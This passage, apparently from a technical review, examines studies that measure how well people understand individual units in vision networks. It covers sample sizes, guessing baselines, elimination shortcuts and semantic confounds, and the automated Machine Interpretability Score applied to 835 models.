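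They then calculated that they needed 86 units for a 95% chance of detecting a difference of that size. They assumed a Mann–Whitney U test, which compares the ranks of the scores and so doesn't require them to follow a bell curve, and a significance threshold of 0.01, which allows for up to five tests on the same data. With 30 answers per unit and 40 trials per worker, 86 units would have needed 64.5 workers, so they used 84 units and 63 workers.

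The researchers took the 10-point threshold from the pilot and gave no separate argument that smaller differences don't matter. Since guessing gives a score of 50%, 10 points is a fifth of the usable scale. Raising a model's score from 80% to 90% would halve the mistakes people make about its units, and someone choosing between two otherwise equal models might well care about a difference of five points.

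### Scores of about 80%

With natural exemplars, all nine models scored about 80%. The differences between them were small, and none reached the threshold for practical relevance.

The results don't support the idea that larger models have clearer units. ConvNeXt-B, the largest model, and ViT-B/32, one of the next largest, both scored lower than GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest. Making a network deeper or wider, or replacing convolutions with a transformer, had little effect on scores. Training on 400 million captioned images gave about the same average scores as training on ImageNet.

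Photographs helped people more than synthetic images did for every model tested with both, so the laboratory result for GoogLeNet holds for other networks too. People also judged their own accuracy less well with synthetic images. For almost all the models, people shown photographs were usually right more often when they were confident, but this held for two models at most with synthetic images.

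The clearest difference between two models was that, with synthetic references, people did substantially better on the adversarially trained Robust ResNet-50 than on the ordinary ResNet-50. The robust model also significantly outscored every other model except GoogLeNet. This fits the reason for including it, since optimising pixels for an ordinary network can find adversarial patterns that mean nothing to a person, and a robust network has fewer of them. But photographs were far more helpful than synthetic images even for the robust model, so adversarial training mainly seems to have improved the synthetic images. A score therefore depends on the type of explanation as well as the unit, and a model can improve with one type while barely changing with another.

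How well people understood a unit from photographs only weakly predicted how well they understood it from synthetic images. This suggests that units aren't just easy or hard to understand, and that the type of image matters too. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.46 for WideResNet-50, 0.37 for GoogLeNet and 0.31 for ConvNeXt-B, but only 0.11 for ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50. Noise partly explains why the correlations are low, since each score rests on only 30 answers, but it probably doesn't explain why the models differ so much.

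### Which differences were significant

Zimmermann and colleagues compared every pair of models with a Conover test, which, like the Mann–Whitney test, uses ranks. Nine models make 36 pairs, and with so many tests some differences would look significant by chance, so they applied Holm's correction. The smallest p-value then has a threshold of 0.05/36, or about 0.0014, the next smallest 0.05/35, and so on. Most of the differences with natural exemplars were not significant, and neither were most of those with synthetic images.

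The correction for 36 tests is sensible, but it makes small differences hard to find, and the experiment was planned for only five tests. With a standard error of 0.023, a true difference of 10 points between two models would pass the strictest threshold nearly 90% of the time, but a true difference of five points would pass only about 15% of the time. A non-significant result is therefore good evidence against a 10-point difference but little evidence against a five-point one.

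Colin and colleagues give the study's scores as 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. That gap is about 1.3 standard errors, and one would often see a gap of that size if the two models were equally interpretable or if the true gap were six points.

On the study's project page, Zimmermann and colleagues write that GoogLeNet "is still more interpretable than eight state-of-the-art vision models". Most of the differences between the models could be due to chance, so the tests support only the paper's more careful claim that none of the models is easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

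### Accuracy and human-likeness

The nine models range from about 60% to 85% in accuracy on ImageNet, but their interpretability scores vary much less. Zimmermann and colleagues found no relationship between accuracy and interpretability with natural exemplars. With synthetic images, the more accurate models tended to score lower, and it is mainly on this basis that they suggest modern models sacrifice interpretability for accuracy.

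That trend rests on seven models, and Robust ResNet-50 may account for some of it. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy, and here it raised the synthetic scores, so this model alone would tilt the trend downwards. The trend also appears only with synthetic explanations, the weaker type. If more accurate models had more confusing units, people should have struggled with the photographs too.

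Zimmermann and colleagues found that models whose decisions were more like people's didn't have more interpretable units. They measured human-likeness by each model's average rank on the benchmark that Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues had built to compare models with people. The result counts against the second step of the argument that more data makes models more human-like and therefore easier to understand. A model can apparently give the same answers as people, and even make the same mistakes, without having units that people find clearer.

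With only nine models, though, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level, so a moderate link between human-likeness and interpretability would probably have gone unnoticed.

### Early and late layers

Zimmermann and colleagues also tested whether units deeper in a network are easier or harder to understand. For each model, they averaged the scores of the units in each layer and correlated these averages with the layer's position.

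| Model | Correlation between score and depth |
|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.28 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.17 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.16 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.09 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.39 (*p* < 0.01) |
| WideResNet-50 | −0.16 |
| ConvNeXt-B | −0.09 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.26 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.64 (*p* < 0.001) |

In seven of the nine models, a layer's depth had little relation to how easy its units were to understand. In the two CLIP models, later layers were clearly easier to understand than earlier ones, and this pattern was much weaker in the same architectures trained on ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that training on very large datasets might make later layers more interpretable at the expense of early ones.

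This is the only place in the study where the amount of training data may have made a visible difference, and a model's average score doesn't show it. If large-scale training raises the scores of late layers as much as it lowers those of early layers, the average stays the same, but anyone studying late layers would still see an improvement.

The explanation is less certain than the pattern. A correlation within one model shows that its later layers score higher than its earlier ones, but not whether the later layers got better or the earlier ones got worse. The conclusion about which layers changed relies on the averages being similar, and those are uncertain by a few points. The captions could also be the cause, since matching images with text might push the later layers towards things that people have words for, regardless of the number of images.

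### Does any pair of models differ only in scale?

Measuring the effect of model size ideally requires two models with the same architecture, training data and training procedure but different sizes. ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50 come closest, since WideResNet-50 is ResNet-50 with wider layers and between two and three times as many parameters. Zimmermann and colleagues listed this pair under architecture instead of size, but it's a useful test of the superposition argument for scale. The two models' scores didn't differ by a practically relevant amount. However, this compares only two networks, and the wider one may simply have stored more features.

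The comparison between GoogLeNet and ConvNeXt-B covers a much larger range, but the networks also differ in almost everything else, including the type of block, the training recipe and the layers from which the test units came. GoogLeNet's units all came from the ends of its Inception modules, while other convolutional networks also contributed units from normalization layers. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), a later automated analysis, found that units in normalization layers tend to score slightly lower than units in convolution layers. Part of GoogLeNet's good result may therefore come from the choice of layers.

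ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 can each be compared with a CLIP counterpart trained on more images, but neither comparison isolates the effect of the number of images. CLIP training also replaces class labels with captions, and ImageNet's selected photographs with miscellaneous pictures from the web. If more images raised the scores and captions lowered them, or the other way round, the two effects could cancel. Separating them would require training the same network with the same objective on, say, one million, 20 million and 400 million images of the same kind.

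The test may also have been slightly unfair to the CLIP models, because all the reference and query images came from ImageNet, whichever data a model had learned from. Suppose a unit in a CLIP model responds to company logos. ImageNet has few of those, so the unit's top photographs might be a mixture of signs, packaging and sports shirts, and a participant would struggle to see what they share. For the models trained on ImageNet, the photographs are the ones that shaped the units. Using the same images for every model makes the task uniform, but it could hide an advantage of training on more varied data.

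The best-controlled comparison in the study is between ResNet-50 and its robust version, which share the same architecture and training data. This comparison tests the effect of adversarial training, but it does not test the effect of dataset or model size.

Scores may also mean slightly different things for different models. In a control experiment on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, Colin and colleagues found that ruling out the wrong image helped people more with one model than with the other. This makes differences of two or three points between models hard to interpret, even if they are real.

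Researchers can design a cleaner test by training the models themselves. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) does this with eleven models trained on three datasets, controlling depth and the initial weights, and assesses explanations from five methods. Larger models did not consistently produce explanations that scored better on localisation. The study concerns explanations of a model's decisions rather than of single units, so it can't settle whether unit interpretability depends on dataset or model size, but nobody has run a human prediction experiment on units with comparable control.

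### What the flat result rules out

The study's 76,000 accepted trials make each model's score fairly precise, but its evidence about scale is more limited. The comparison across model sizes includes only nine models, or seven with synthetic images, and the comparison across dataset sizes includes only two pairs of models. More responses about the same nine models would narrow the error bars without showing how much of each score comes from size and how much from architecture.

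ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/32 both scored below GoogLeNet. Given an uncertainty of about 4.5 points either way, neither is likely to truly beat GoogLeNet by more than that on this test. If scores rose by 10 points for every tenfold increase in parameters, and other design changes didn't offset the gain, ConvNeXt-B should have scored about 11 points higher than GoogLeNet. Size could still have a benefit that large, but only if the newer architecture and training recipe lowered the score by at least as much as the extra parameters raised it.

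This experiment couldn't detect a small benefit or a small loss from model size. If a tenfold increase in parameters added two points, the expected gain from GoogLeNet to ConvNeXt-B would be a little over two points, which the experiment couldn't distinguish from zero. The study therefore provides decent evidence that interpretability doesn't improve substantially as a side effect of making models bigger and more accurate. It provides much less evidence about the effect of size with everything else held equal.

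In practice, whether popular models have become more interpretable may matter more than the effect of scale alone, because people rarely scale up a network without changing anything else. The models that became popular over those years did not have units that were easier to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants interpretable units will have to design for them, which follows from this result even if scale itself has a small effect in either direction.

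They acknowledged that they couldn't test every model, and that the developers of the largest vision model at the time had not released its weights. That model has 22 billion parameters, about 250 times as many as ConvNeXt-B. Based on the trends among their nine models, they thought testing more was unlikely to change their findings drastically. This is a long extrapolation from a 13-fold range of model sizes, although the trend gives no reason to expect a sudden improvement.

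They also considered two other objections. One is that the models may already be interpretable, but researchers haven't found the right way to explain them. They accepted that this was possible, but pointed out that they had used the two best and most widely used methods. The other is that the test assumes that features line up with individual units, which need not hold under superposition. They replied that people scored well above chance, so looking at single units can't be entirely misguided, although models may also store features in other ways.

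The models' similar scores also come from the easiest version of the task. Scores fell sharply for two of the models when the researchers used slightly less extreme query images. If people get nearly every trial right on many units in every model, the average can hide differences in how clear the models' units are.

### The released data

Zimmermann and colleagues published the responses as a dataset called ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI). It contains the participant's choice, confidence rating and reaction time for every answer, along with the query and reference images for 767 units. The accepted responses form the main part, and the rejected ones are available separately for development and debugging. The first public version, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), had more than 120,000 responses, of which more than 69,000 were accepted. Both figures are somewhat lower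 than those in the final paper.

They hoped that others would use the data to build automatic measures that predict how well people will understand a unit. Such a measure would avoid the cost of human experiments, and developers could train networks to score well on it. They didn't fix a split between training and test data, because a measure that has to work on new models needs a different split from one that only has to work on new units of a model already in the training data.

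The nine models have similar average interpretability scores, but scores vary widely between units within a single model. Zimmermann and colleagues tested two simple explanations for the variation between units.

The first was contrast. People might find it easier to spot what activates a unit if its activation peaks sharply in one part of the image than if it is spread out. The researchers measured the local contrast in the activation maps of the seven convolutional networks and correlated it with the units' scores. The correlations ranged from −0.24 to 0.14. Five of the seven were negative, the opposite of the expected direction, and only one was significant at the 5% level.

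The second was sparseness. A unit that rarely activates might respond to something specific, which should be easier to recognise than something common. They measured sparseness as the share of values in a unit's activation map that are zero or below, and as the share of images for which the whole map is zero or below. They found no meaningful relationship between either measure and the scores.

That conclusion is slightly too negative for the second measure. It correlated positively with the scores in eight of the nine models, reaching 0.40 in CLIP ResNet-50, 0.34 in DenseNet-201 and 0.29 in Robust ResNet-50, all with *p*-values of about 0.01 or less. In WideResNet-50, the correlation was −0.10. Units that are inactive on most images may be somewhat easier to understand, but the effect is weak and varies too much between models to be a general predictor.

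Noise in the scores also limits how well any measure can predict them. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel simulated new sets of 30 answers per unit and estimated that even an excellent measure would reach a correlation of only about 0.82 with the human scores in the dataset. A correlation of 0.40 is about half of that estimated maximum. Contrast and sparseness describe how a unit's activations are distributed, not what the images look like to a person.

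## What happens to the score when the task is changed

People scored about 80% for all nine models on a version of the matching task that used the images activating each unit most and least as references and queries. To find out what people rely on, researchers have changed the query images, the strongly activating references and the weakly activating references, one at a time. Scores fell with each change.

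### Less extreme query images

Borowski and colleagues had planned to test query images whose activations were closer together. Zimmermann and colleagues did this as part of their comparison of nine models, but only for ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50. They kept the reference images at the extremes of each unit's ranking of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, but took the strongly activating query from further down the ranking and the weakly activating query from further up.

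| Difficulty | Percentile of the strong query | Approximate rank |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | above the 99.98th | 181 to 200 |
| Medium | 99th | 12,800 |
| Hard | 95th | 64,000 |
| Very hard | 85th | 192,000 |

Accuracy fell as the queries became less extreme, with a sharp drop between the easy and medium versions. With synthetic references, it was close to chance at medium difficulty. Zimmermann and colleagues didn't test synthetic images on anything harder, because people had done fairly badly with them in the easy version.

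Zimmermann and colleagues describe the step from easy to medium as small, which is true in percentiles, but the medium query ranks at least 64 times lower than the easy one. Still, it activates the unit more than 99% of photographs do, so you might expect someone who understood the unit to recognise most medium queries.

Almost every unit became harder as the queries became less extreme, but the size of the drop had little to do with the unit's score in the easy version. Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that units with high scores don't necessarily stay interpretable in a harder task. The easy scores could still be useful for ranking units. If every unit lost exactly 20 points, the drop would be unrelated to the easy score, yet the order of the units wouldn't change. Noise also hides part of any relationship between the drop and the easy score. If people's true accuracy on a unit is 80%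 in the easy version and 65% in the medium one, and each score is based on 30 answers, the measured drop has a standard error of about 11 points.

Because of an oversight, only 63 of the 80 units in this experiment were the same at every level of difficulty. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the analysis with those 63 and again found a rapid decline in scores. They had seen a similar pattern in the occlusion task, where people did better when the two queries' activations were further apart.

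Only two of the nine models were given the harder tests, so this experiment doesn't show whether all nine would still score about the same on less extreme images. Scale could improve scores on images from the middle of the ranking without affecting scores on the easy test.

### Is the harder task fair?

Suppose a channel responds only to feathers. About 60 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are birds, with roughly 1,300 photographs each, so about 78,000 photographs, or 6%, show feathers. The strong query would still show a bird at the 99th and 95th percentiles. At the 85th it would show something without feathers, and the correct answer would depend on small influences that make the channel respond slightly more to one featherless photograph than to another. If the channel responded only to one species of bird, that species' 1,300 photographs would fill just the top 0.1% of the ranking. Even the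 medium query would then show something else, and someone who understood the channel perfectly would have to guess.

People may do worse on the harder task because they misunderstood the unit, or because the references don't show what causes its moderate activations. Zimmermann and colleagues considered a version of the second explanation. If a unit's activations formed several separate peaks, including a small one at the top, the references might come from one peak and the harder queries from another. Each peak might correspond to a different behaviour, and the task would then make little sense. They plotted the activations of 15 randomly chosen GoogLeNet units and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, so they expected the harder queries to reflect the same behaviour as the easy ones.

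This reply is only partly convincing. GoogLeNet was not one of the two models they retested. More importantly, a single peak doesn't imply a single cause. Many small influences on a channel can add up to a smooth curve, and the photographs with feathers could blend into its upper end without forming a second peak. The weaker activations could also come from a mixture of features, as in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks.

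The harder task is still a fair test of whether seeing the extremes lets people predict how a unit responds to images in general. Geirhos and colleagues had proved that the extremes can't guarantee this for an arbitrary unit, which left open whether they are a better guide in trained networks. In these two networks, people's predictions got much worse well before the queries reached the middle of the ranking. That drop matters to anyone who wants to predict how a unit responds to ordinary photographs, whether it comes from the people or the units.

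### Reference images that carry no information

Scoring above the 50% expected from guessing on a forced choice between two images doesn't necessarily show that a participant has learned what the unit responds to, because they can rule out the query image that resembles the weakly activating references. Some of Borowski and colleagues' participants said they did this. In an example from Colin and colleagues, it is easy to see from the weakly activating images that the unit isn't a corn detector, but hard to say what the strongly activating images have in common. If one of the queries shows corn, the participant can rule it out and get the trial right.

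To measure how much this shortcut helps, Colin and colleagues ran a control experiment on two of the nine models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, at about position 25,000 of 50,000, which give little or no information about what activates the unit. If the task measured only how well people understand the feature, participants should have scored 50%.

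Participants scored higher for both models. For ResNet-50, 62 participants answered 2,480 trials, 60.0% of them correctly (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%). For ViT-B/32, 46 participants answered 1,840 trials, 53.6% of them correctly (51.3% to 55.9%). The two baselines differ by 6.4 points, about four times the standard error of the difference if the answers are independent, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

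In Borowski and colleagues' laboratory, people who saw no references performed close to chance, which suggests that people can learn little about the correct answer from the query images alone. The extra accuracy in the control probably comes from the weakly activating references.

An automated version of the matching task makes the shortcut easy to see. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar the images look. To decide whether query A or query B is the strongly activating one, the program in effect calculates

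[similarity of A to the strong references − similarity of B to the strong references] + [similarity of B to the weak references − similarity of A to the weak references]

and the more positive the total, the more it favours A. If the strong references are random photographs, the first bracket averages about zero. The second bracket is unaffected, so the program can still do better than chance. People don't necessarily weigh the two kinds of evidence equally, but they can use both.

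The elimination shortcut can still draw on true knowledge about a unit, for example that pictures of corn barely activate a channel or push its activation far below zero. But researchers read the score as a measure of how well people understand what activates the unit. Elimination could account for up to 10 of the 33 points by which people beat 50% for ResNet-50, and up to about 4 of 30 for ViT-B/32.

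Multiple-choice tests for language models have the same weakness. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model trained only on the answer options got 51% on MMMU Pro, a test of questions about images, without seeing the image or the question. The same approach got 34% on SuperGPQA, a test of specialist knowledge. Guessing would give 10% on either test. The accuracy of someone who knows nothing relevant therefore has to be measured for each test, and Colin and colleagues' results suggest that in the matching task it also has to be measured for each network.

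### Correcting for the baseline

Colin and colleagues subtracted each model's baseline from its score in the nine-model comparison, which reversed the order of the two models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, similarly defines an explanation's usefulness as people's accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
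|---|---|---|
| Score | 83% | 80% |
| Baseline with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Score minus baseline | 23 points | 26.4 points |
| Score corrected for guessing | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Colin and colleagues report a 27-point difference for ViT-B/32. They conclude that raw scores from this protocol can't be compared across architectures, and that ignoring the baseline in comparisons can lead to the wrong conclusion.

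The baseline matters, but subtracting it from the score isn't a good way to account for it. If people answered every trial correctly for both models, ResNet-50 would score 40 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 would score 46.4 points above. Subtraction would put ViT-B/32 6.4 points ahead only because its lower baseline leaves more room for improvement.

The usual correction for guessing in tests avoids this problem. Suppose people recognise the feature in a share *k* of the trials and always answer those correctly. In the remaining trials they do as well as people in the control experiment, who are right with probability *b*. The overall score *s* is then

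*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*b*

and solving for *k* gives

*k* = (*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*).

In percentages, this is (score − baseline)/(100 − baseline). It comes to 23/40, or 57.5%, for ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4, or 56.9%, for ViT-B/32, so the two models are nearly tied.

The comparison between the two models therefore changes depending on whether we use the raw, subtracted or corrected scores, but none of the differences is reliable. The 3.4-point gap after subtraction has a standard error of about 2.7 points, because it also includes the uncertainty of the two baselines. This gap is about 1.3 standard errors, the same as the raw gap, so the reversed ranking is no better established than the original one.

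The corrected scores are also less precise than they look, because dividing by 0.4 multiplies any error in ResNet-50's score by 2.5. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, revised 2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues repeated the original task on ResNet-50 with nearly the same units, replacing each channel from a convolution layer with its counterpart in the normalization layer that follows. Participants scored 78.8%, compared with 83% in the nine-model study, a figure Colin and colleagues had read off a chart. They reasonably regarded this as a successful replication. But using 78.8% in the correction lowers ResNet-50's result from 57.5% to 47%, a drop of 10.5 points, while the two corrected models differ by only 0.6 points.

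The formula's assumptions are also doubtful. People may look at the weakly activating references less when the strong ones are informative. The control would then overstate how much elimination helped in the original task, and the correction would subtract too much. People who see nine random photographs may also invent a pattern and follow it to the wrong answer, in which case the control would understate that help and the correction would subtract too little. The 57% figure is a rough estimate, but a better guide than 80% to how often people recognised what activates a unit.

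The 6.4-point gap between the baselines matters most when comparing models. Suppose two networks both score 80%, one with ResNet-50's baseline and the other with ViT-B/32's. Their corrected scores are 50% and 56.9%, a difference of about seven points that the raw scores don't show. Colin and colleagues measured the baseline for only two of the nine models, and the baselines of the other seven could differ by as much or more. A difference of a few points between any two models is therefore weak evidence of which one people understand better.

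This still doesn't show that scale helps. ViT-B/32 has more than three times as many parameters as ResNet-50, but the two score about the same after the correction. Baselines could hide a large benefit of scale only if they were much lower in the larger models, and the one available comparison shows only a moderate difference in that direction. The finding that scores don't rise with scale still holds, but with wider margins of error than the nine-model study reported.

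Colin and colleagues responded to the shortcut by dropping the forced choice. In their later experiments, people point to a feature in a single image or describe it in words, so there is no second image to rule out.

### When the subject of the photograph gives the answer away

In the 2024 study, Colin and colleagues tried to fix the forced-choice task instead. They were concerned that if a unit responds to something found mainly in one ImageNet class, its two reference panels will show different classes. A unit for fish scales, for example, would have fish in one panel and perhaps dogs in the other. If the queries are a fish and a dog, a participant can sort them by kind of animal without noticing the scales.

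They call this the semantic confound because people can use the meaning of the pictures instead of the visual pattern that drives the unit. Knowing what the pictures show helps people both match the fish to the other fish and rule out the dog.

In a good control, the weak references show the same kinds of things as the strong ones but without the pattern. If the pattern is scales and the strong references show fish, the weak ones should also show fish, ideally with no visible scales. The two panels then differ less in subject, so participants have to look for something else that separates them.

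For each unit, Colin and colleagues took the 400 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs that activated it least. They searched these for nine images with the same ImageNet labels as the strongly activating references. When there weren't enough, they moved up WordNet, a database that arranges words from specific to general, and searched again with a broader label. A search for huskies might become a search for dogs and then for carnivores. Within four rounds they had nine matches for every unit except one, which they left out.

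The uncontrolled version used nine weakly activating images from the bottom 20, regardless of what they showed. The control therefore changes the images in the panel and also makes them slightly less extreme.

People's average score for ResNet-50's channels fell from 78.8% (± 1.5 points) to 76.2% (± 1.6). Different participants took the two versions, and the drop is a little over two standard errors, so it's probably real but small. There are reasons to suspect that the control didn't remove much of the confound, so the small drop doesn't necessarily show that the subject of the photographs mattered little.

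The validation set has only 50 photographs per class, and the 400 least activating images would include 0.4 from each class if they were spread evenly. For a unit that responds to fish scales, even fewer of these images will be fish. The search therefore often has to use a broad category, and if the label becomes as general as "animal", one panel can still show fish and the other dogs. The control works worst for units whose feature is almost always present in the classes that contain it, which are also the units that need it most.

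Colin and colleagues looked through the trials, thought they had only partly solved the problem, and left a better design to future research. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* reports a similar case with language models. GoldenSwag is a version of the multiple-choice test HellaSwag that is harder for models prompted with only the answer options and no question. But models trained on the options alone scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. GoldenSwag had removed the cues that the prompted models used, but the options still contained plenty that models could learn to use through training.

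We also can't tell from the small drop how much of the 60% baseline comes from the subject of the pictures, because Colin and colleagues measured that baseline with the original panels. Repeating the measurement with matched panels would answer this. If people who saw uninformative strong references still scored 60%, the matching would have failed to remove the shortcut, but if they scored 50%, we could use the raw scores with much more confidence.

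### What a score of 80% says about one unit

A score of 80% for a unit supports only the claim that people who have seen the images that activate it most and least can usually tell which of two new images from the same extremes activates it more. If the score comes from 30 answers, their long-run accuracy could easily be anywhere from about 66% to 94%.

People who score 80% have probably understood the unit in fewer than 80% of trials, because they can get some right by guessing. Correcting for guessing gives 60% with a baseline of 50%, and 50% with ResNet-50's higher baseline, so people may have recognised the feature in only about half of the trials. Those baselines are also averages over many units. For a unit whose weakly activating images all show corn, elimination alone might produce a score of 80%, while for a unit with a varied weak panel it might not help at all.

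A high score doesn't show that a unit responds to only one thing. If a channel responds strongly to both cats and cars, its nine strong references would probably include both. When the strong query is a car and the weak one is a plate, anyone can match the car to the cars in the references, and they could match a cat in the same way. People could therefore score close to 100% on this polysemantic unit. The score would be lower if the mixture were too varied to recognise, so some polysemantic units would get lower scores, but the score doesn't measure polysemanticity itself.

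The score also doesn't show that people have found the right level of description, since someone who thinks a dog unit responds to animals in general will still choose a dog over a bus. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) finds the same problem with a common test of written explanations, in which people check whether a description fits the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. This test measures only recall, the share of those inputs that the description covers. "Animal" covers every dog, so it gets a perfect score. The matching task is a little stricter because the description must also exclude the weak query, but that query comes from the far end of the ranking, so even a very broad description usually excludes it.

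A photograph of a cat would expose the mistake, and it would probably activate a dog unit at a level between the extremes. That is a good reason to include such images, even though harder queries can be unfair to units with rare features. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates how well a written description fits a unit's activations across all inputs. People rate only a sample, chosen to favour the most informative inputs, which costs about 30 times less than sampling uniformly. A similar design for reference images could measure how well people predict a unit's response to a typical photograph, which a score of 80% on the extremes doesn't show.

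## Automated scoring of 835 vision models

Testing whether interpretability scores depend on model size or training data requires hundreds of models, far more than human participants can cover. Researchers have therefore given the matching task to programs that estimate how similar two images look to people.

### A first automated participant

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, wrote a program that does the matching task. For each query image, it finds the most similar strongly activating reference, then it picks the query with the closer match. It ignores the weakly activating references, so it can't use the elimination shortcut that helps people.

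Klindt and colleagues measured similarity with LPIPS, which runs two images through an image classifier and compares the responses at several layers. To check the program, they compared its choices with those people had made in the nine-model study. Agreement was best in the early layers of ResNet-50, where the area under the ROC curve reached 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They considered this a good first proxy and limited their further analyses of artificial networks to an early layer.

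For many units, the program answered nearly every trial correctly, so its accuracy couldn't be used to rank them. Klindt and colleagues therefore ranked units without using prediction, by an interpretability index equal to the average visual similarity among the five images that activate a unit most.

### From similarities to a score

In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues, now joined by Klindt, automated the whole task, including the weakly activating references. They called the result the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS).

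The automated scoring used DreamSim to measure how similar images are. DreamSim uses several vision networks to turn each image into a list of numbers, then takes the cosine similarity of two lists. This is 1 when the lists are proportional and about 0 when they have nothing in common. DreamSim's developers fine-tuned the networks to match people's judgements of image similarity.

Call the strongly and weakly activating queries *q*⁺ and *q*⁻, and the two sets of nine references *E*⁺ and *E*⁻. Let *s*(*q*, *E*) be the average similarity between a query and the nine images in a set. For each query, the program calculates how much closer it is to the strong references than to the weak ones:

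Δ⁺ = *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁻)

Δ⁻ = *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁻)

If the unit is easy to understand, Δ⁺ should be well above Δ⁻. The program's probability of choosing correctly is

*p* = σ((Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)/α)

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α = 0.16 sets how fast the probability rises. A unit's MIS is the average of *p* over 20 trials.

Suppose the strong query has an average similarity of 0.45 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, while the weak query has 0.28 and 0.40. Then Δ⁺ is 0.15 and Δ⁻ is −0.12, a difference of 0.27. Dividing by 0.16 gives about 1.69, and σ(1.69) is about 0.84. If both queries were equally close to both sets, *p* would be 0.5. A narrow margin adds just over 0.5 to the total, and a wide one adds nearly 1. MIS can therefore still distinguish between units for which the program would always choose correctly.

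The published formula and the one in the preprint, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), both multiply by α instead of dividing by it. Multiplying by 0.16 would give the example a probability of only 0.51. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the difference can't exceed 4, and no unit could score above σ(0.64), or about 0.65. But Zimmermann and colleagues report groups of units that average 0.99. Dividing by 0.16 gives scores in the reported range, so α is most likely a divisor.

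They set α using a random 5% of the units that people had judged, so that MIS would cover about the same range as the human scores. The two scores are therefore at similar levels partly because of this calibration. Comparing how the two scores rank the units is a fairer test, because changing α has little effect on the MIS ranking.

On average, scoring every unit of a model takes less than an hour on one graphics processor. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that scoring all their models with human participants would cost more than a billion dollars.

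### Does the score predict people's answers?

They first compared MIS with the human scores from the nine-model study and found a correlation of 0.98 across models. This is based on 14 data points, because two of the nine models had been tested in several settings. People had scored about the same on all nine models in the easy task, so much of the variation among the 14 points probably comes from harder versions of the task. The correlation is therefore good evidence that MIS falls when people find the task harder, but weaker evidence that MIS can rank models that people found about equally easy.

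Similarity measures that work poorly for single units also do well on this test, because averaging over a model's units hides most of their errors. LPIPS and DISTS, two older measures, gave correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 across models, but about 0.5 and 0.70 for individual units, compared with 0.80 for DreamSim.

The correlation of 0.80 is close to the ceiling of 0.82 set by noise in the human scores. Showing that another similarity measure is better would therefore require more human answers.

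Zimmermann and colleagues also used MIS to predict the results of a new experiment. In both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they selected the 42 untested units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest. The top groups averaged 0.99 in both models, and the bottom groups averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. The researchers then ran the matching task with 236 crowd workers.

People scored highest on the units with the highest MIS, lowest on those with the lowest, and in between on randomly chosen units, and all of these differences were significant. The human scores were close to the predictions, with a correlation of 0.85 across the new units. Taking units from the two extremes makes a high correlation easier to get, but the experiment still shows that MIS can identify a network's clearest and most confusing units before anyone looks at them.

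The bottom group of units in ResNet-50 scored about 60%, roughly what Colin and colleagues' participants scored on that model when the references were uninformative. The references for these units may have told people almost nothing about what activates them.

### More than 70 million units

Zimmermann and colleagues then scored every unit in 835 models, except units in the first and last layers and units whose activation never changes. Almost all the models came from timm, a public library of image models, and all had at least some training on ImageNet.

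The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. GoogLeNet scored highest, and in the human study none of the other eight models had been easier to understand. Most models had similar averages, with larger differences only at the two ends of the ranking.

These averages aren't directly comparable to the human ones, because they count every unit equally and so give more weight to wide layers.

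The best units were about equally clear in every model. The 95th percentile of the unit scores was close to 0.95 throughout, but the 5th percentile varied much more. Models with a low average mostly had a longer tail of confusing units.

In the models with the widest spread, the scores formed two groups. The larger group resembled the distribution in other models, and the smaller one lay slightly above 0.5, the score expected from guessing. The four models with the widest spread were three versions of ResMLP and one of GMixer, which combine information from different parts of an image with linear layers instead of convolution or attention. Some of their units may respond to where something is in the image, which a comparison of whole images would largely miss.

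Researchers could find a few clear units to study in any of these models, but explaining a whole layer also means explaining the units that are hard to interpret.

Zimmermann and colleagues also ran the program on a harder version of the task, which people had done for only two models. This version takes the queries from the 2nd and 98th percentiles of each unit's activations instead of the extremes. GoogLeNet still ranked first among the nine models from the human study, and ConvNeXt-B and the two vision transformers still ranked last. This is some evidence against the idea that newer models do better on less extreme images.

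### Accuracy and size

More accurate models tended to have lower scores. Zimmermann and colleagues give the correlation with ImageNet accuracy as −0.50 in their text and −0.54 in their chart. At −0.54, accuracy would account for about 29% of the variation in scores between models. In the human study, this trend appeared only with synthetic images, but here it appears with photographs.

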